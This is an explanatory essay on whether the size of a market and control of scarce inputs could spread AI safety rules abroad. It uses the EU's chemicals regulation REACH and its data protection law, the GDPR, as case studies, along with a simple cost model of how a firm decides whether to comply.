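# Can trade leverage spread AI safety rules when trade relations fragment?

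## How a market's rules spread abroad, and what trade fragmentation changes

Governments usually write rules for companies on their own territory, but some of those rules come to govern conduct elsewhere because firms and governments abroad depend on trade with the country that made them. A country with many paying customers can refuse entry to foreign firms that ignore its rules (market-access leverage). A country that controls something others need, such as advanced computer chips, can refuse to supply it (supply leverage). A small number of companies build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and sell access to them around the world. If a jurisdiction with a large market or a scarce input made safety rules for those models, the rules could become a worldwide norm without a treaty. They could also stop at its borders, especially if world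 trade is splitting into rival blocs.

Market-access leverage works on sellers and is as strong as their loss from staying out, while supply leverage works on buyers and lasts until they find or build a substitute. Market-access leverage can also spread rules beyond the market that set them, because a manufacturer that has redesigned a product to enter a large market may find it cheapest to sell that version everywhere. A buyer that accepts conditions to obtain chips usually gains nothing by passing them on to third countries, so the supplier has to impose the conditions on each buyer separately and check that each one complies.

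### Company spillover and legal copying

The best-known case of market-access leverage is the Brussels Effect, in which the pull of the EU's market spreads its rules abroad without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). It takes two forms. In company spillover (the de facto effect), firms apply one jurisdiction's rule to their products worldwide, though no other law requires it. In legal copying (the de jure effect), other governments write a similar rule into their own law. Phone chargers illustrate both. After the EU required a common charger, Apple dropped its own iPhone connector worldwide, and the British government then considered a similar requirement (Zach Meyers, *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, Competition Policy International, 2025).

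The political scientist David Vogel described the mechanism in the 1990s, using the United States as his example. Firms that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict consumer and environmental standards, and since one production process costs less than two, they had a reason to make everything to the Californian standard. Vogel called this the California effect. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argued that market size and economies of scale were not enough to explain it, because the United States, China and Japan also have very large markets but none had the EU's reach across so many fields of law. Bradford also thought that earlier scholars had focused too much on legal copying, since companies often follow EU rules even when no foreign legislature changes its laws.

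Bradford originally argued that spillover turns into copying through lobbying. An exporter that has paid to meet EU rules competes at home with firms that have not, so it asks its own government to impose the rules on them too. Evidence that EU rules spread this way is thin. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes this route as common for American and Californian rules but demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and audits. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford also gave simpler motives. EU law is detailed and exists in many languages, so a government with few regulatory staff can adopt it almost as written. If that is the main route, copying does not depend on spillover. Other governments may copy a rule that companies follow only in Europe, or copy none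 of the rules that companies follow everywhere.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford sets out five conditions for company spillover. One is the size of the market relative to a firm's other sales. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals hardly affected them, while Korean and Japanese makers with large European sales adapted. Another is regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write workable rules and fine or exclude firms that break them. The EU has a lot of this capacity in competition policy but little in corporate taxation, which its member states still control.

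The jurisdiction must also prefer strict standards, because a firm that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy the laxer ones. Until the 1980s, the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adjusted to them. The rule must also apply to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that will not move away to escape it. Consumers will not leave the EU to avoid a toy-safety standard, but a bank can move its trading out of the EU to avoid a tax on financial transactions.

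These four conditions ensure that companies comply inside the regulated market. Companies extend that compliance to other markets only if the remaining condition, non-divisibility, also holds, meaning that keeping both a compliant and a non-compliant version costs more than complying everywhere. For example, in 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell, another American company, after the US authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended the deal worldwide.

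The obstacle to dividing in that case was legal. It can also be technical or economic, and those two are often hard to tell apart. An American farmer who wanted to grow genetically modified crops for the home market and conventional ones for Europe would have to prevent pollen drift between fields and keep separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers have found it easier to grow only varieties that the EU has approved. In other cases dividing is easy. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could sell different versions in different places, and a company can pay one minimum wage in Germany and another in Vietnam without losing efficiency.

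Siegmann and Anderljung add the requirement that the industry include firms that sell in several markets. EU chemicals rules spread because the chemicals trade is global, but EU metals rules did not, because most metal firms sell within one region and almost no firms were in a position to spread the rules abroad. Frontier AI easily meets this requirement. Non-divisibility is harder to meet, and it ultimately depends on cost.

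### The firm's choice as a small model

When a large market tightens its rules, a foreign firm can leave, sell a compliant version there and the old version elsewhere, or sell the compliant version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung set the decision out as a tree and an inequality. A simplified version needs five quantities:

- P is the firm's profit in the regulated market, before any compliance cost.
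- K is the fixed cost of developing a compliant version.
- Vh is the running cost of compliance inside the regulated market.
- Va is the running cost of compliance outside it, if the firm sells the compliant version there too.
- S is the cost of keeping two versions.

Leaving costs the firm P, splitting costs K + Vh + S, and complying everywhere costs K + Vh + Va. The firm takes the cheapest option, so company spillover happens only if Va is below S and P is above K + Vh + Va. The numbers in this table are invented.

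| Invented case | Leave | Keep two versions | Comply everywhere | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100, K = 20, Vh = 5, Va = 15, S = 25 | 100 | 50 | 40 | Comply everywhere |
| The same, but S = 10 | 100 | 35 | 40 | Keep two versions |
| The same as the top row, but P = 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 | Leave |

K and Vh appear in both options that keep the firm in the market, so they cancel out, and the choice between one version and two depends only on Va and S. A market can therefore be so valuable that no firm would leave it and still have no influence on what those firms do elsewhere.

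Besides engineering, Va includes compliance work that grows with the number of users. By one 2021 estimate that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and applying a stricter moderation rule worldwide would mean hiring many more. A large market outside the regulated one therefore tends to raise Va. Va also depends on how buyers abroad respond to the compliant product. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand take the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, and such extra sales lower Va and could even make it negative. If buyers abroad find the compliant product slower or more irritating, the lost sales raise Va.

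S depends mostly on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, or "fork" in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. Tesla forked late and cheaply when it used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver-assistance system only in Europe. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot also allows a late, cheap fork, since a developer can comply by adding a line to the user interface. But a rule about training data could force a developer to train the whole model twice. S also includes the cost of distinguishing regulated customers from others and of preparing separate paperwork for other regulators, though to distinguish customers, an online service may need to do little more than check where a user's internet address is.

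A market that loses value after companies have adapted to its rules keeps more influence than one that was never worth adapting to, because a firm cannot recover K by leaving. In the bottom row of the table, a firm facing the rule for the first time would give up a profit of 30 rather than pay 40. A firm that had already developed the compliant version would stay, because it would pay only the running costs of 20 to keep that profit.

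### Three effects of trade fragmentation

Trade fragmentation is the shift of trade, investment and technology towards politically aligned partners through tariffs, export bans and the formation of blocs. In the model, it can lower P and S and add a cost for the regulator.

Fragmentation most obviously lowers P. Tariffs reduce a foreign firm's margins, and public bodies that prefer suppliers from friendly countries take away some of its customers. If P falls far enough, the firm leaves the market and the rule no longer influences it. In the invented example, P could fall from 100 to just above 40 before the firm changed its behaviour.

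S has less room to fall. In the example, spillover ends once it drops from 25 to below 15. If political pressure has already led a company to build separate versions for separate blocs, adding one more difference between them costs little, so S is lower. China, India and Indonesia have laws that require firms to keep or process data about their residents inside the country, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected such laws to weaken the Brussels Effect for this reason. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reports that firms are moving production closer to the markets where they sell. Trade statistics would not show the end of spillover, because the company would still sell in the regulated market and obey its rules there.

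Conflicting rules can also stop a firm from selling one version everywhere. Bradford argued that when two equal powers disagree, the stricter rule prevails. This is right when the rules lie on a single scale from lax to strict, as limits on a toxic metal do, but not when one bloc forbids what another requires. The firm then has to make separate versions or leave one of the two markets, however expensive that is.

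The remaining effect is retaliation, a trade penalty that another government imposes on a jurisdiction because of its rules. Its cost, R, falls on the regulator and does not enter the firm's calculation. The regulator will keep the rule only if it values the rule at more than R. The penalty can hit unrelated industries. For example, a tariff imposed in response to a law on digital platforms can hurt carmakers or winegrowers, who then have a reason to campaign against the law. The threat of a penalty may be enough to persuade the regulator to weaken or delay its rule. Bradford thought in 2014 that foreign governments could do little against EU rules and called them "passive spectators". By January 2025 Meyers, in the Competition Policy International article, expected that a second Trump administration might retaliate more aggressively, and American tariff measures over the following two years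 tested that expectation.

R matters more for AI than the fall in P does, because a tariff on goods does not directly reduce revenue from digital services. Customs officers collect tariffs on physical goods at the border, so they collect nothing on a European company's subscription to an American AI model. Tariffs can still hurt the provider indirectly, for instance by making computing equipment more expensive or slowing the customer's economy. But they leave its European sales, and so its reason to comply with European rules, largely intact. According to the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), the volume of trade in digitally delivered services grew by 5.7% in 2025, a year of steep American tariff increases, against 4.6% for goods. These figures are consistent with the argument, although many things besides tariffs affect them.

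### How far trade has fragmented

WTO economists measure fragmentation by sorting countries into two hypothetical blocs, based on how they vote in the UN General Assembly, and comparing the growth of goods trade within and between the blocs. In an early calculation reported by the news outlet TRENDS MENA, trade between the blocs had grown 4 to 6% more slowly than trade within them. The gap held fairly steady in 2023 and 2024 and widened again in 2025, according to a WTO text on the site eTrade for all.

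The United States and China account for much of the widening. American imports from China fell 29% in 2025. Total trade between the two countries shrank by roughly a quarter, or about $170 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (April 2026)* (2026). Some of this trade now passes through other countries. China sent more of its exports to other parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and UNCTAD describes "connector economies", including Vietnam, Indonesia, Cambodia and Egypt, which serve as logistics hubs or assembly points between the big powers. Bilateral figures therefore exaggerate how far the two economies have separated.

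A different measure is the share of world trade on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a WTO member charges all other members the same tariff on a given product. The WTO estimated in March 2026 that this share had fallen to 72%, from 80% in 2024, a large drop for so short a time. This means countries are discriminating more between trading partners, which is not quite the same as forming blocs, since the American tariffs of 2025 hit allies as well as rivals.

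Trade has kept growing despite this fragmentation. Trade in goods and services grew about 4.7% in 2025, while world output grew 2.9%. The WTO credits this partly to limited retaliation and to exemptions that kept the tariffs firms paid below the announced rates. In March 2026 it expected growth in goods trade to slow to 1.9% for the year, but by October it had raised that forecast to 3.9% despite the war in the Middle East, according to the Associated Press' *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, published in December, adds that many countries are signing new trade agreements even as restrictions multiply.

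The totals make trade look stronger than it is, because investment in AI, chiefly in computers and network equipment, contributed almost half of the growth in goods trade in 2025. Cross-border investment looks weaker in industries exposed to tariffs. The WTO cites an UNCTAD projection that foreign direct investment in those with long supply chains, such as textiles, electronics and machinery, would fall by 25% in 2025.

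These figures are limited evidence about AI rules. They mostly count goods, and the sharpest break is between the United States and China, but the EU's leverage over frontier developers depends on sales of American services in Europe. The figures don't indicate that P has fallen for those services, and they contain no information about S.

### The dispute over the EU's economic weight

Even without trade fragmentation, the EU's leverage might fade because Europe is growing more slowly than the rest of the world. In 2014 Bradford described the EU as the world's largest economy, with output of about $17 trillion, compared with $15 trillion for the United States and $8 trillion for China. The American economy has since overtaken it. Bauer and Pandya, in *EU Autonomy, the Brussels Effect, and the Rise of Global Economic Protectionism*, expect the EU's share of world output to fall to 9% by 2050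 and urge it to liberalise if it wants to keep its influence.

Bauer and Pandya also criticize the EU for the Brussels Effect. Governments that imitate EU laws adjust them to local politics, so companies face a patchwork of rules that are similar but not the same. This is a serious point because, in the model, a firm that must adapt its product to twenty national variants has already given up on a single version, and S is low. Their statistics support a narrower claim than the one they make. Using an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they find that services trade rules tightened in 80% of the country-and-sector cases they examined in the EU between 2018 and 2022, up from 31% in the four years before. On the separate index for digital services, rules tightened in 5% of cases between 2018 and 2022 and did not change in 91%.

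Meyers replies in the Competition Policy International article that major importers set the rules in cross-border trade, because exporters care about how much they can sell to a market rather than its total output. The EU takes about 30% of the world's services imports, and its lead over other importers has grown since 2012. Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, more than either earned anywhere else outside the United States. A manufacturer that finds EU rules too burdensome can ship its stock to another continent. But an online service is already on sale nearly everywhere, and an extra user costs it almost nothing to serve, so if it leaves Europe it loses its European revenue without gaining any elsewhere.

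Meyers has the stronger argument here. Bradford's test is how much a firm sells in the regulated market compared with its other markets, and a forecast of output in 2050 is weak evidence of that. The sales and import figures are somewhat too high, though. "Europe" in company accounts covers more than the EU, and Apple's European segment even includes India, the Middle East and Africa. The EU's share of world services imports is also more informative if it excludes trade between EU members, and the WTO publishes its ranking of importers with and without that trade. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung compared several rough methods in 2022 and concluded that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market. That share is enough to make leaving expensive for a large developer, though still possible.

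But importing power affects only P. Meyers lists companies that stayed in Europe but complied with its rules only there. Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser for the EU alone. Google changed its listings of shopping-comparison sites only in Europe, and Meta responded to EU privacy law by offering paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram only there. Apple instead withheld its new AI features from European customers but kept selling them phones.

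## The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH

Chemical makers face versions of the EU's rules in several countries outside it, unlike the technology companies that confined their compliance to Europe. The EU adopted the original rules, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in December 2006. Previously, European authorities had to show that a chemical already on the market was dangerous before they could act against it. Companies had to test only substances introduced after 1981, which exempted roughly 100,000 older ones, most of them with little published safety data. REACH made manufacturers and importers responsible for showing that their chemicals are safe to use.

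### How REACH works

A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and describe its hazards and uses. The company may not sell the substance without registering it, a principle known as "no data, no market". It can start selling once its file is complete, without waiting for regulators to approve the substance. Regulators use the file later to decide whether the substance needs controls. Larger volumes require more data. A company must add a chemical safety assessment from ten tonnes a year, and may need to provide long-term animal studies at the highest volumes.

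Companies had ten years to register existing chemicals, starting with the largest volumes. When the last deadline passed in May 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 separate filings, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. The filings far outnumber the substances because each maker or importer registers for itself. Companies with the same substance must still submit their test data jointly and share the cost, to avoid repeating animal tests. Usually one company prepares the common file and the others pay for access to it. Safety data therefore belongs to companies that charge for it, which later caused Britain a great deal of trouble.

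Foreign manufacturers have no duties under REACH, according to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. The duty to register falls on each EU importer. But a foreign manufacturer can appoint an "only representative", a person or firm in the EU that registers on behalf of all its importers, according to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). This is attractive because otherwise each importer would have to register separately and might need to know what is in the product. Of the 9,030 registrations that ECHA counted for the 2013 deadline, 2,086 came from such representatives.

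Stricter controls apply to the most dangerous chemicals. ECHA keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or persist in the body, and suppliers must tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of one. The EU can move a substance from this list to the authorisation list, which sets a date after which nobody in the EU may use it without permission. It can also restrict a substance by banning it or limiting its use for everyone.

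Authorisation covers only the use of a listed substance inside the EU, which limits its leverage abroad. A factory elsewhere can treat a product with the substance and ship the finished product to the EU, unless a separate restriction forbids it. Restrictions can also cover imported products, and they are the part of REACH most likely to change how foreign companies make things.

### The campaign against REACH

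The US government and the American chemical industry opposed REACH from its early drafts. A 2004 report for Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, described how officials worked on their arguments with chemical companies. It also quoted State Department cables in which Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, told American diplomats to raise objections with European governments. The main objections were that the law would cost too much and obstruct trade.

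The European Commission weakened the plan between its draft of May 2003 and its formal proposal that October. It exempted polymers (the long-chain molecules that make up plastics) from registration, dropped the safety assessment for volumes under ten tonnes and cut the tests for small volumes. It estimated the proposal's direct cost to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over eleven years, about 80% less than the May draft's.

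It is hard to say how much US pressure contributed to these cuts. European chemical companies wanted them too, and in September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission about the industry's competitiveness. The United States did not get the change that would have helped it most, an exemption for imports from the duty to supply data. It kept complaining about REACH in a WTO committee for years, but never brought a formal dispute or imposed a tariff over it. Because REACH faced lobbying but not retaliation, its survival is weak evidence about how EU digital law will fare under American tariff threats.

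### What other governments copied

South Korea, Turkey, China and Taiwan all introduced laws that people in the industry call the local REACH. These laws vary a lot in how much of REACH they include.

| Place and law | Features taken from REACH | Features left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, act of 2013 | Registration of new and existing substances, joint filing, representatives for foreign makers | Began with 510 selected existing substances and extended registration to the rest from 2019; has an authorisation procedure but has hardly used it |
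| Turkey, regulation of 2017 | Almost everything, including authorisation and restriction | Requires files in Turkish, prepared by a certified expert; has split its registration deadline into stages running to 2030 |
| China, measures of 2010, replaced in 2021 | Data requirements that rise with volume, local agents for foreign makers | Covers only substances missing from a national inventory of more than 45,000; no authorisation on the EU model |
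| Taiwan, amendment of 2013 | Registration of new and existing substances | Asks for full data on only 106 selected existing substances; no authorisation on the EU model |

Turkey's law is the only near-complete copy of REACH. Turkey had a special reason to copy it, since it is in a customs union with the EU and, as a candidate for membership, has undertaken to adopt EU law. China's law is the loosest copy. China already had a notification system for new chemicals in 2003, before REACH existed, and it left out REACH's most ambitious part, the duty to produce data on chemicals already in use.

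South Korea is the strongest evidence for the Brussels Effect because it adopted REACH's central features without a treaty obligation to follow Europe. But the Korean parliament also had a domestic reason to act. In 2011, investigators linked disinfectants used in household humidifiers to fatal lung disease, and the scandal created strong public demand for chemical testing. The EU provided a ready-made design for the law, but it probably wasn't why parliament acted. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that, for REACH, no one had demonstrated the lobbying by exporters that Bradford described.

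The United States did not copy REACH, although its companies had as much reason as any to want equal rules at home. When Congress reformed American chemicals law in 2016, it gave the Environmental Protection Agency more power to order tests and review existing substances, but it did not require companies to register all existing substances with safety data.

Companies also have to repeat paperwork when other countries copy REACH without mutual recognition. A company with a complete European file still has to register in South Korea and Turkey, each time in another language and often with another fee for the data.

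### Did companies change their products?

The usual example of company spillover is Dow Chemical, which announced in 2006 that it would follow REACH across its global operations. Dow made this pledge before the law took effect, so it doesn't show what the company later did, let alone what the industry did.

The registration figures show that foreign makers supply data to Europe. They can't show whether those makers changed what they sell elsewhere, because ECHA counts only substances made in or imported into the EU and its close partners. Registration by itself also requires little change to a product. A solvent is chemically the same with or without a European registration, so a company can register it for Europe and change nothing for its customers in Brazil. In the cost model, keeping two versions costs almost nothing here, because the company sells the same product everywhere and only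 files extra paperwork in Europe.

REACH can still influence other countries through the information it produces. *From Brussels with Love* (2009), by the legal scholar Joanne Scott, traced how American campaigners and state governments could use European data and lists of hazardous chemicals in their own disputes. This influence on regulators and activists is real, but it doesn't establish that manufacturers reformulated their products.

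A rule that only required AI developers to hand over safety test results would probably work like registration. Developers would sell the same models everywhere, and people outside the regulated market would gain only if the results became public or led someone to change the models.

Restrictions and authorisation are the parts of REACH that could plausibly lead companies to reformulate products worldwide. A manufacturer that has found a substitute for a banned plasticiser may prefer to run one production line for all markets, and a company that sells finished goods in Europe may ask all its suppliers about substances on the candidate list. Proving the effect would require data on what products sold outside Europe contained before and after each restriction. A researcher would also have to separate the effect of REACH from that of other laws, such as the American limits on certain plasticisers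 in toys, in force since 2008. Without such data, the claim that REACH changed products worldwide is reasonable for some goods but unproven for the industry as a whole.

### Britain's separate system

Brexit was close to an experiment because, at the end of 2020, Great Britain replaced REACH with UK REACH, an almost identical law for a much smaller market. Northern Ireland still applies the EU version. British companies had experience with REACH, and at the 2018 deadline they had filed 4,396 of the 32,515 registrations, more than companies from any other country except Germany, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

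About 20,000 substances on the British market had EU registrations, but the EU did not pass the safety data to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), so the government required companies to register the substances again. *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), by Defra, the British environment ministry, puts the one-off cost of re-registration under the original rules at about £2 billion, within a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion. This is roughly £100,000 per substance for safety information that mostly exists already. The head of the Chemical Business Association, a trade group, told Manufacturing Chemist that the industry had paid more than half a billion pounds for EU registration before Brexit.

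The government has repeatedly postponed these costs. According to Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025), it first set a single deadline of October 2021, then replaced it with three stages starting in 2023. In 2023 it moved the start to 2026. *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) moved the deadlines again, to 2029, 2030 and 2031. Ministers valued the latest delay at £83 million, largely because companies would pay later. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such estimates, accepted the case for delay in its *RPC Opinion* (2026) but suggested that the ministry clarify why Britain needed a new system at all if the HSE could use EU data in the meantime.

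These delays are good evidence that market size matters. The EU and Britain set the same registration requirement in nearly the same words, and companies met it in the EU. In Britain, industry warned that companies might choose not to register, leaving fewer substances on sale. Defra took this concern seriously enough to design a cheaper scheme. Industry had an interest in exaggerating the danger, and its warning is untested because no deadline has arrived yet. But the warning was credible in Britain, as it would not have been in the EU, because companies had to cover the same fixed cost from much smaller sales.

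British controls on dangerous substances also fell behind. IBTimes UK reported at one point that the EU had adopted eight new restrictions since Brexit and Britain none. According to Iqbal's *UK REACH vs EU REACH* (2026), the EU added 42 substances to its candidate list while the British list did not change. The HSE added 15 substances to the British list in June 2026, according to Freyr Solutions' *UK and EU REACH*. Hardly any of this divergence was deliberate, and Defra itself calls it unintended and blames the slowness of the British system.

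Britain left the EU partly to write its own rules, but it now intends to follow EU chemicals decisions, on which it has no vote, unless it has "compelling reasons" not to. It also plans to ask companies only for their conclusions about a substance's hazards. The HSE could request the underlying data later. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, objects that the regulator could hardly justify departing from an EU decision without the evidence behind it. Defra replied that official hazard classifications go through a separate scientific process. The Alliance of Chemical Associations, an industry group, wants Britain to recognise EU registrations outright. The environmental groups consider it vital that companies register substances in Britain, but want the British system tied explicitly to EU decisions.

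### A shrinking industry and an abandoned revision

The EU's share of world chemical sales fell from 21% in 2009 to 13% in 2024, while China's rose from 24% to 46%, according to the European industry association Cefic. These figures measure what producers in each place sell, so they don't show how much leverage REACH has, which comes from what Europe buys. Andaman Partners' *Europe Still Anchors Global Chemical Trade* (2026) finds that Europe still takes more than a third of world chemical imports. More than half of European trade is within the single market, so the share that foreign makers compete for is much smaller, though still large.

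China has become the EU's leading source of chemical imports (Cefic, *European Chemical Industry*, 2025), so a decline in European production can bring more foreign output under REACH. But the decline probably weakens REACH's influence on products sold outside the EU, because a Chinese producer with an enormous home market has less reason to make everything to a European standard and may find it worthwhile to run a separate line for Europe.

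The decline has also changed politics inside the EU. In 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH, intended partly to improve the quality of registrations and make imports comply more reliably, according to the Council of the EU. After several postponements, the Commission's internal quality-control board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) attributes the decision to growing pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties. The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without Parliament, but it appears to have dropped the registration of polymers, so the exemption from 2003 stands.

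Industry groups had cited global competition in their campaign against parts of the revision. The Food Packaging Forum reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, had counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. The industry groups were worried about producers outside Europe, many of which must meet REACH only for what they sell in Europe. European companies would have had less reason to complain if REACH had changed practice worldwide.

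The Commission is still restricting chemicals under the existing law. By July 2026, it had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform. Roswall said that a restriction on PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals used in products from textiles to electronics, could still come by the end of 2026. Foreign manufacturers would have to find substitutes for the European market to meet a broad PFAS restriction, because filing data would not be enough. They would then have to decide whether to use those substitutes elsewhere.

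## European data protection law and the GDPR

Unlike REACH, which works only through companies that want to sell in Europe, the EU's data protection law also gives foreign governments a direct reason to change their own laws. The current law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replaced a 1995 directive on 25 May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use information about an identifiable person, and that person can ask to see the information or have it corrected or deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

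### Reach over companies and the ban on data transfers

A company with no office in Europe must obey the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, for instance by tracking them across websites. The law therefore already binds African organisations that serve European customers, as Africa Confidential notes. This leverage depends on access to the European market, so it is weak against a company with nothing to lose there. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators fined Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web, a total of about €90 million. Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU, and the Dutch regulator complained that the earlier fines had not changed the firm's conduct.

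The GDPR's other source of leverage is its ban on sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), which has several exceptions, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2019). Data can flow freely to a country if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the sender and the recipient can agree on safeguards, usually in a contract on terms that the Commission has approved. Narrower exemptions cover necessary transfers, such as those for a hotel booking. The ban dates from 1995 and is meant to stop companies from escaping European rules by processing data abroad, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems.

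The ban resembles supply leverage, because the EU withholds data that foreign cloud providers, call centres and advertisers need. It puts pressure on governments, since only they can change surveillance laws or set up an independent regulator. But the approved contracts weaken that pressure a great deal, because companies in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data if they pay for the legal work. A government's gain from adequacy is therefore the money its companies save on that work, plus any business that had gone elsewhere because of the cost.

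### How a country obtains an adequacy decision

To receive an adequacy decision, a country must offer data protection "essentially equivalent" to that under EU law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*), but it need not copy that law. Officials from both sides compare the two systems and negotiate over the gaps. The formal procedure then has four steps (European Commission, *Adequacy decisions*). The Commission proposes a decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states then approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. Companies can then send data to that country as if it were inside the EU.

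Japan had moved towards the European model before it reached a deal. A reform of 2015 gave it an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Talks with the EU ended in July 2018 and the formal procedure began that September, according to SCL's *EU-Japan data adequacy decision adopted*. To close the remaining gaps, Japan made three additions, which Hunton's *European Commission adopts Japan adequacy decision* describes:

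- It wrote supplementary rules on sensitive data, individual rights and the transfer of European data to third countries.
- It set out safeguards on access to European data by the police and intelligence agencies.
- It created a way for Europeans to complain about such access, with the Japanese regulator in charge.

The supplementary rules filled two gaps in Japanese law, but only for data from the EU. The law at the time gave people no right to see data that a company would delete within six months, and it did not treat sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive.

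In return, Japan received an adequacy decision on 23 January 2019 and recognised the EU's system the same day. Nearly all personal data could then move in both directions without special contracts. The EU's decision did not cover transfers to media, academic, religious and political bodies for their own purposes, as Inside Privacy reported. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, said European companies would have "privileged access" to a market of 127 million consumers, in a statement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *EC adopts adequacy decision on Japan*.

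Japan made a separate version of its data protection rules for data from Europe, as Microsoft had done with Windows for the European market. Japan's deal with the EU gave Japanese residents none of the extra rights in that version. In 2020 the Japanese parliament extended one of those rights, access to data kept only briefly, to everyone. The European rule may have served as a model, but Japan was already reviewing its law every three years.

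Brazil is the newest country with an adequacy decision, having exchanged mutual recognition with the EU in January 2026. The two decisions cover a combined 670 million consumers, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Kenya may follow. The *Joint press statement* by McGrath and Kassait (2026), the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's data commissioner, announced progress on 16 November 2026 towards the first such arrangement with an African country. Kenya's 2019 data protection act largely mirrors the GDPR, so few gaps remain, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. But CADE's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments* reports that the formal dialogue with the EU began only in May 2024, so Kenya adopted its law five years before there were negotiations that could reward it.

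An adequacy decision can also restrain a government that already has one. Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit and passed a law in June 2025 that loosened it slightly. The Commission extended Britain's decisions by six months while it examined the changes, then renewed them that December. The renewed decisions expire on 27 December 2031, according to EUbusiness, so British ministers who want to loosen the law further have to consider the next renewal. The Commission supervises other countries more slowly. In its *Questions & Answers on the Japan adequacy decision*, it promised to review Japan's decision after two years, but it published the review after four.

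### How much of the world's privacy law the GDPR explains

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has long tracked data privacy laws, counted 109 countries with one at the start of 2015, 120 at the start of 2017 and 172 at the start of 2025. Seven in ten of those 172 countries therefore had a law more than a year before the GDPR took effect. The pace of adoption has hardly changed, with an average of 5.5 countries a year adopting their first such law in the two years to 2017 and 6.5 a year in the eight years after. In Africa, 36 of 55 states have a data protection law, and Africa Confidential notes that many of these laws are over a decade old.

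Europe did have influence. In 2012 Greenleaf compared 33 laws from outside Europe with the features that set European rules apart from weaker international guidelines, and found most of those features in most of the laws. But this influence came from the 1995 directive and a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, which countries outside Europe can join. The treaty matters here because the Brussels Effect is supposed to work without one.

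The GDPR's own contribution is clearer in the content of newer laws than in their number. Brazil's 2018 law follows it closely. China's 2021 law includes similar individual rights, a similar reach over foreign companies and fines of up to 5% of turnover, but it has no independent regulator. India's 2023 law gives people rights over their data but reverses the European approach to transfers by allowing data to go to any country that the government has not specifically restricted.

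Domestic causes were important here too, as they were for South Korea's chemicals law. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which put pressure on the government to legislate. After a quarter of a century, only sixteen countries and territories have an adequacy decision, including Andorra, Jersey and the Faroe Islands. Some governments without one may have written their laws in the hope of getting it, but most of the 172 evidently had other reasons. There is good evidence that countries borrowed European text, but much less that trade leverage caused them to do so.

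### What companies changed outside Europe

In a clear case of company spillover, Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would give consumers worldwide the main GDPR rights, including the right to see, correct and delete their data.

In April 2018, Reuters reported that Facebook was moving some 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to a contract with its American parent company. Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the GDPR because the law covers data that a company established in the EU handles, wherever the person lives. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but the users it moved could not rely on the GDPR if it broke that promise. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made the same change to its contracts that May.

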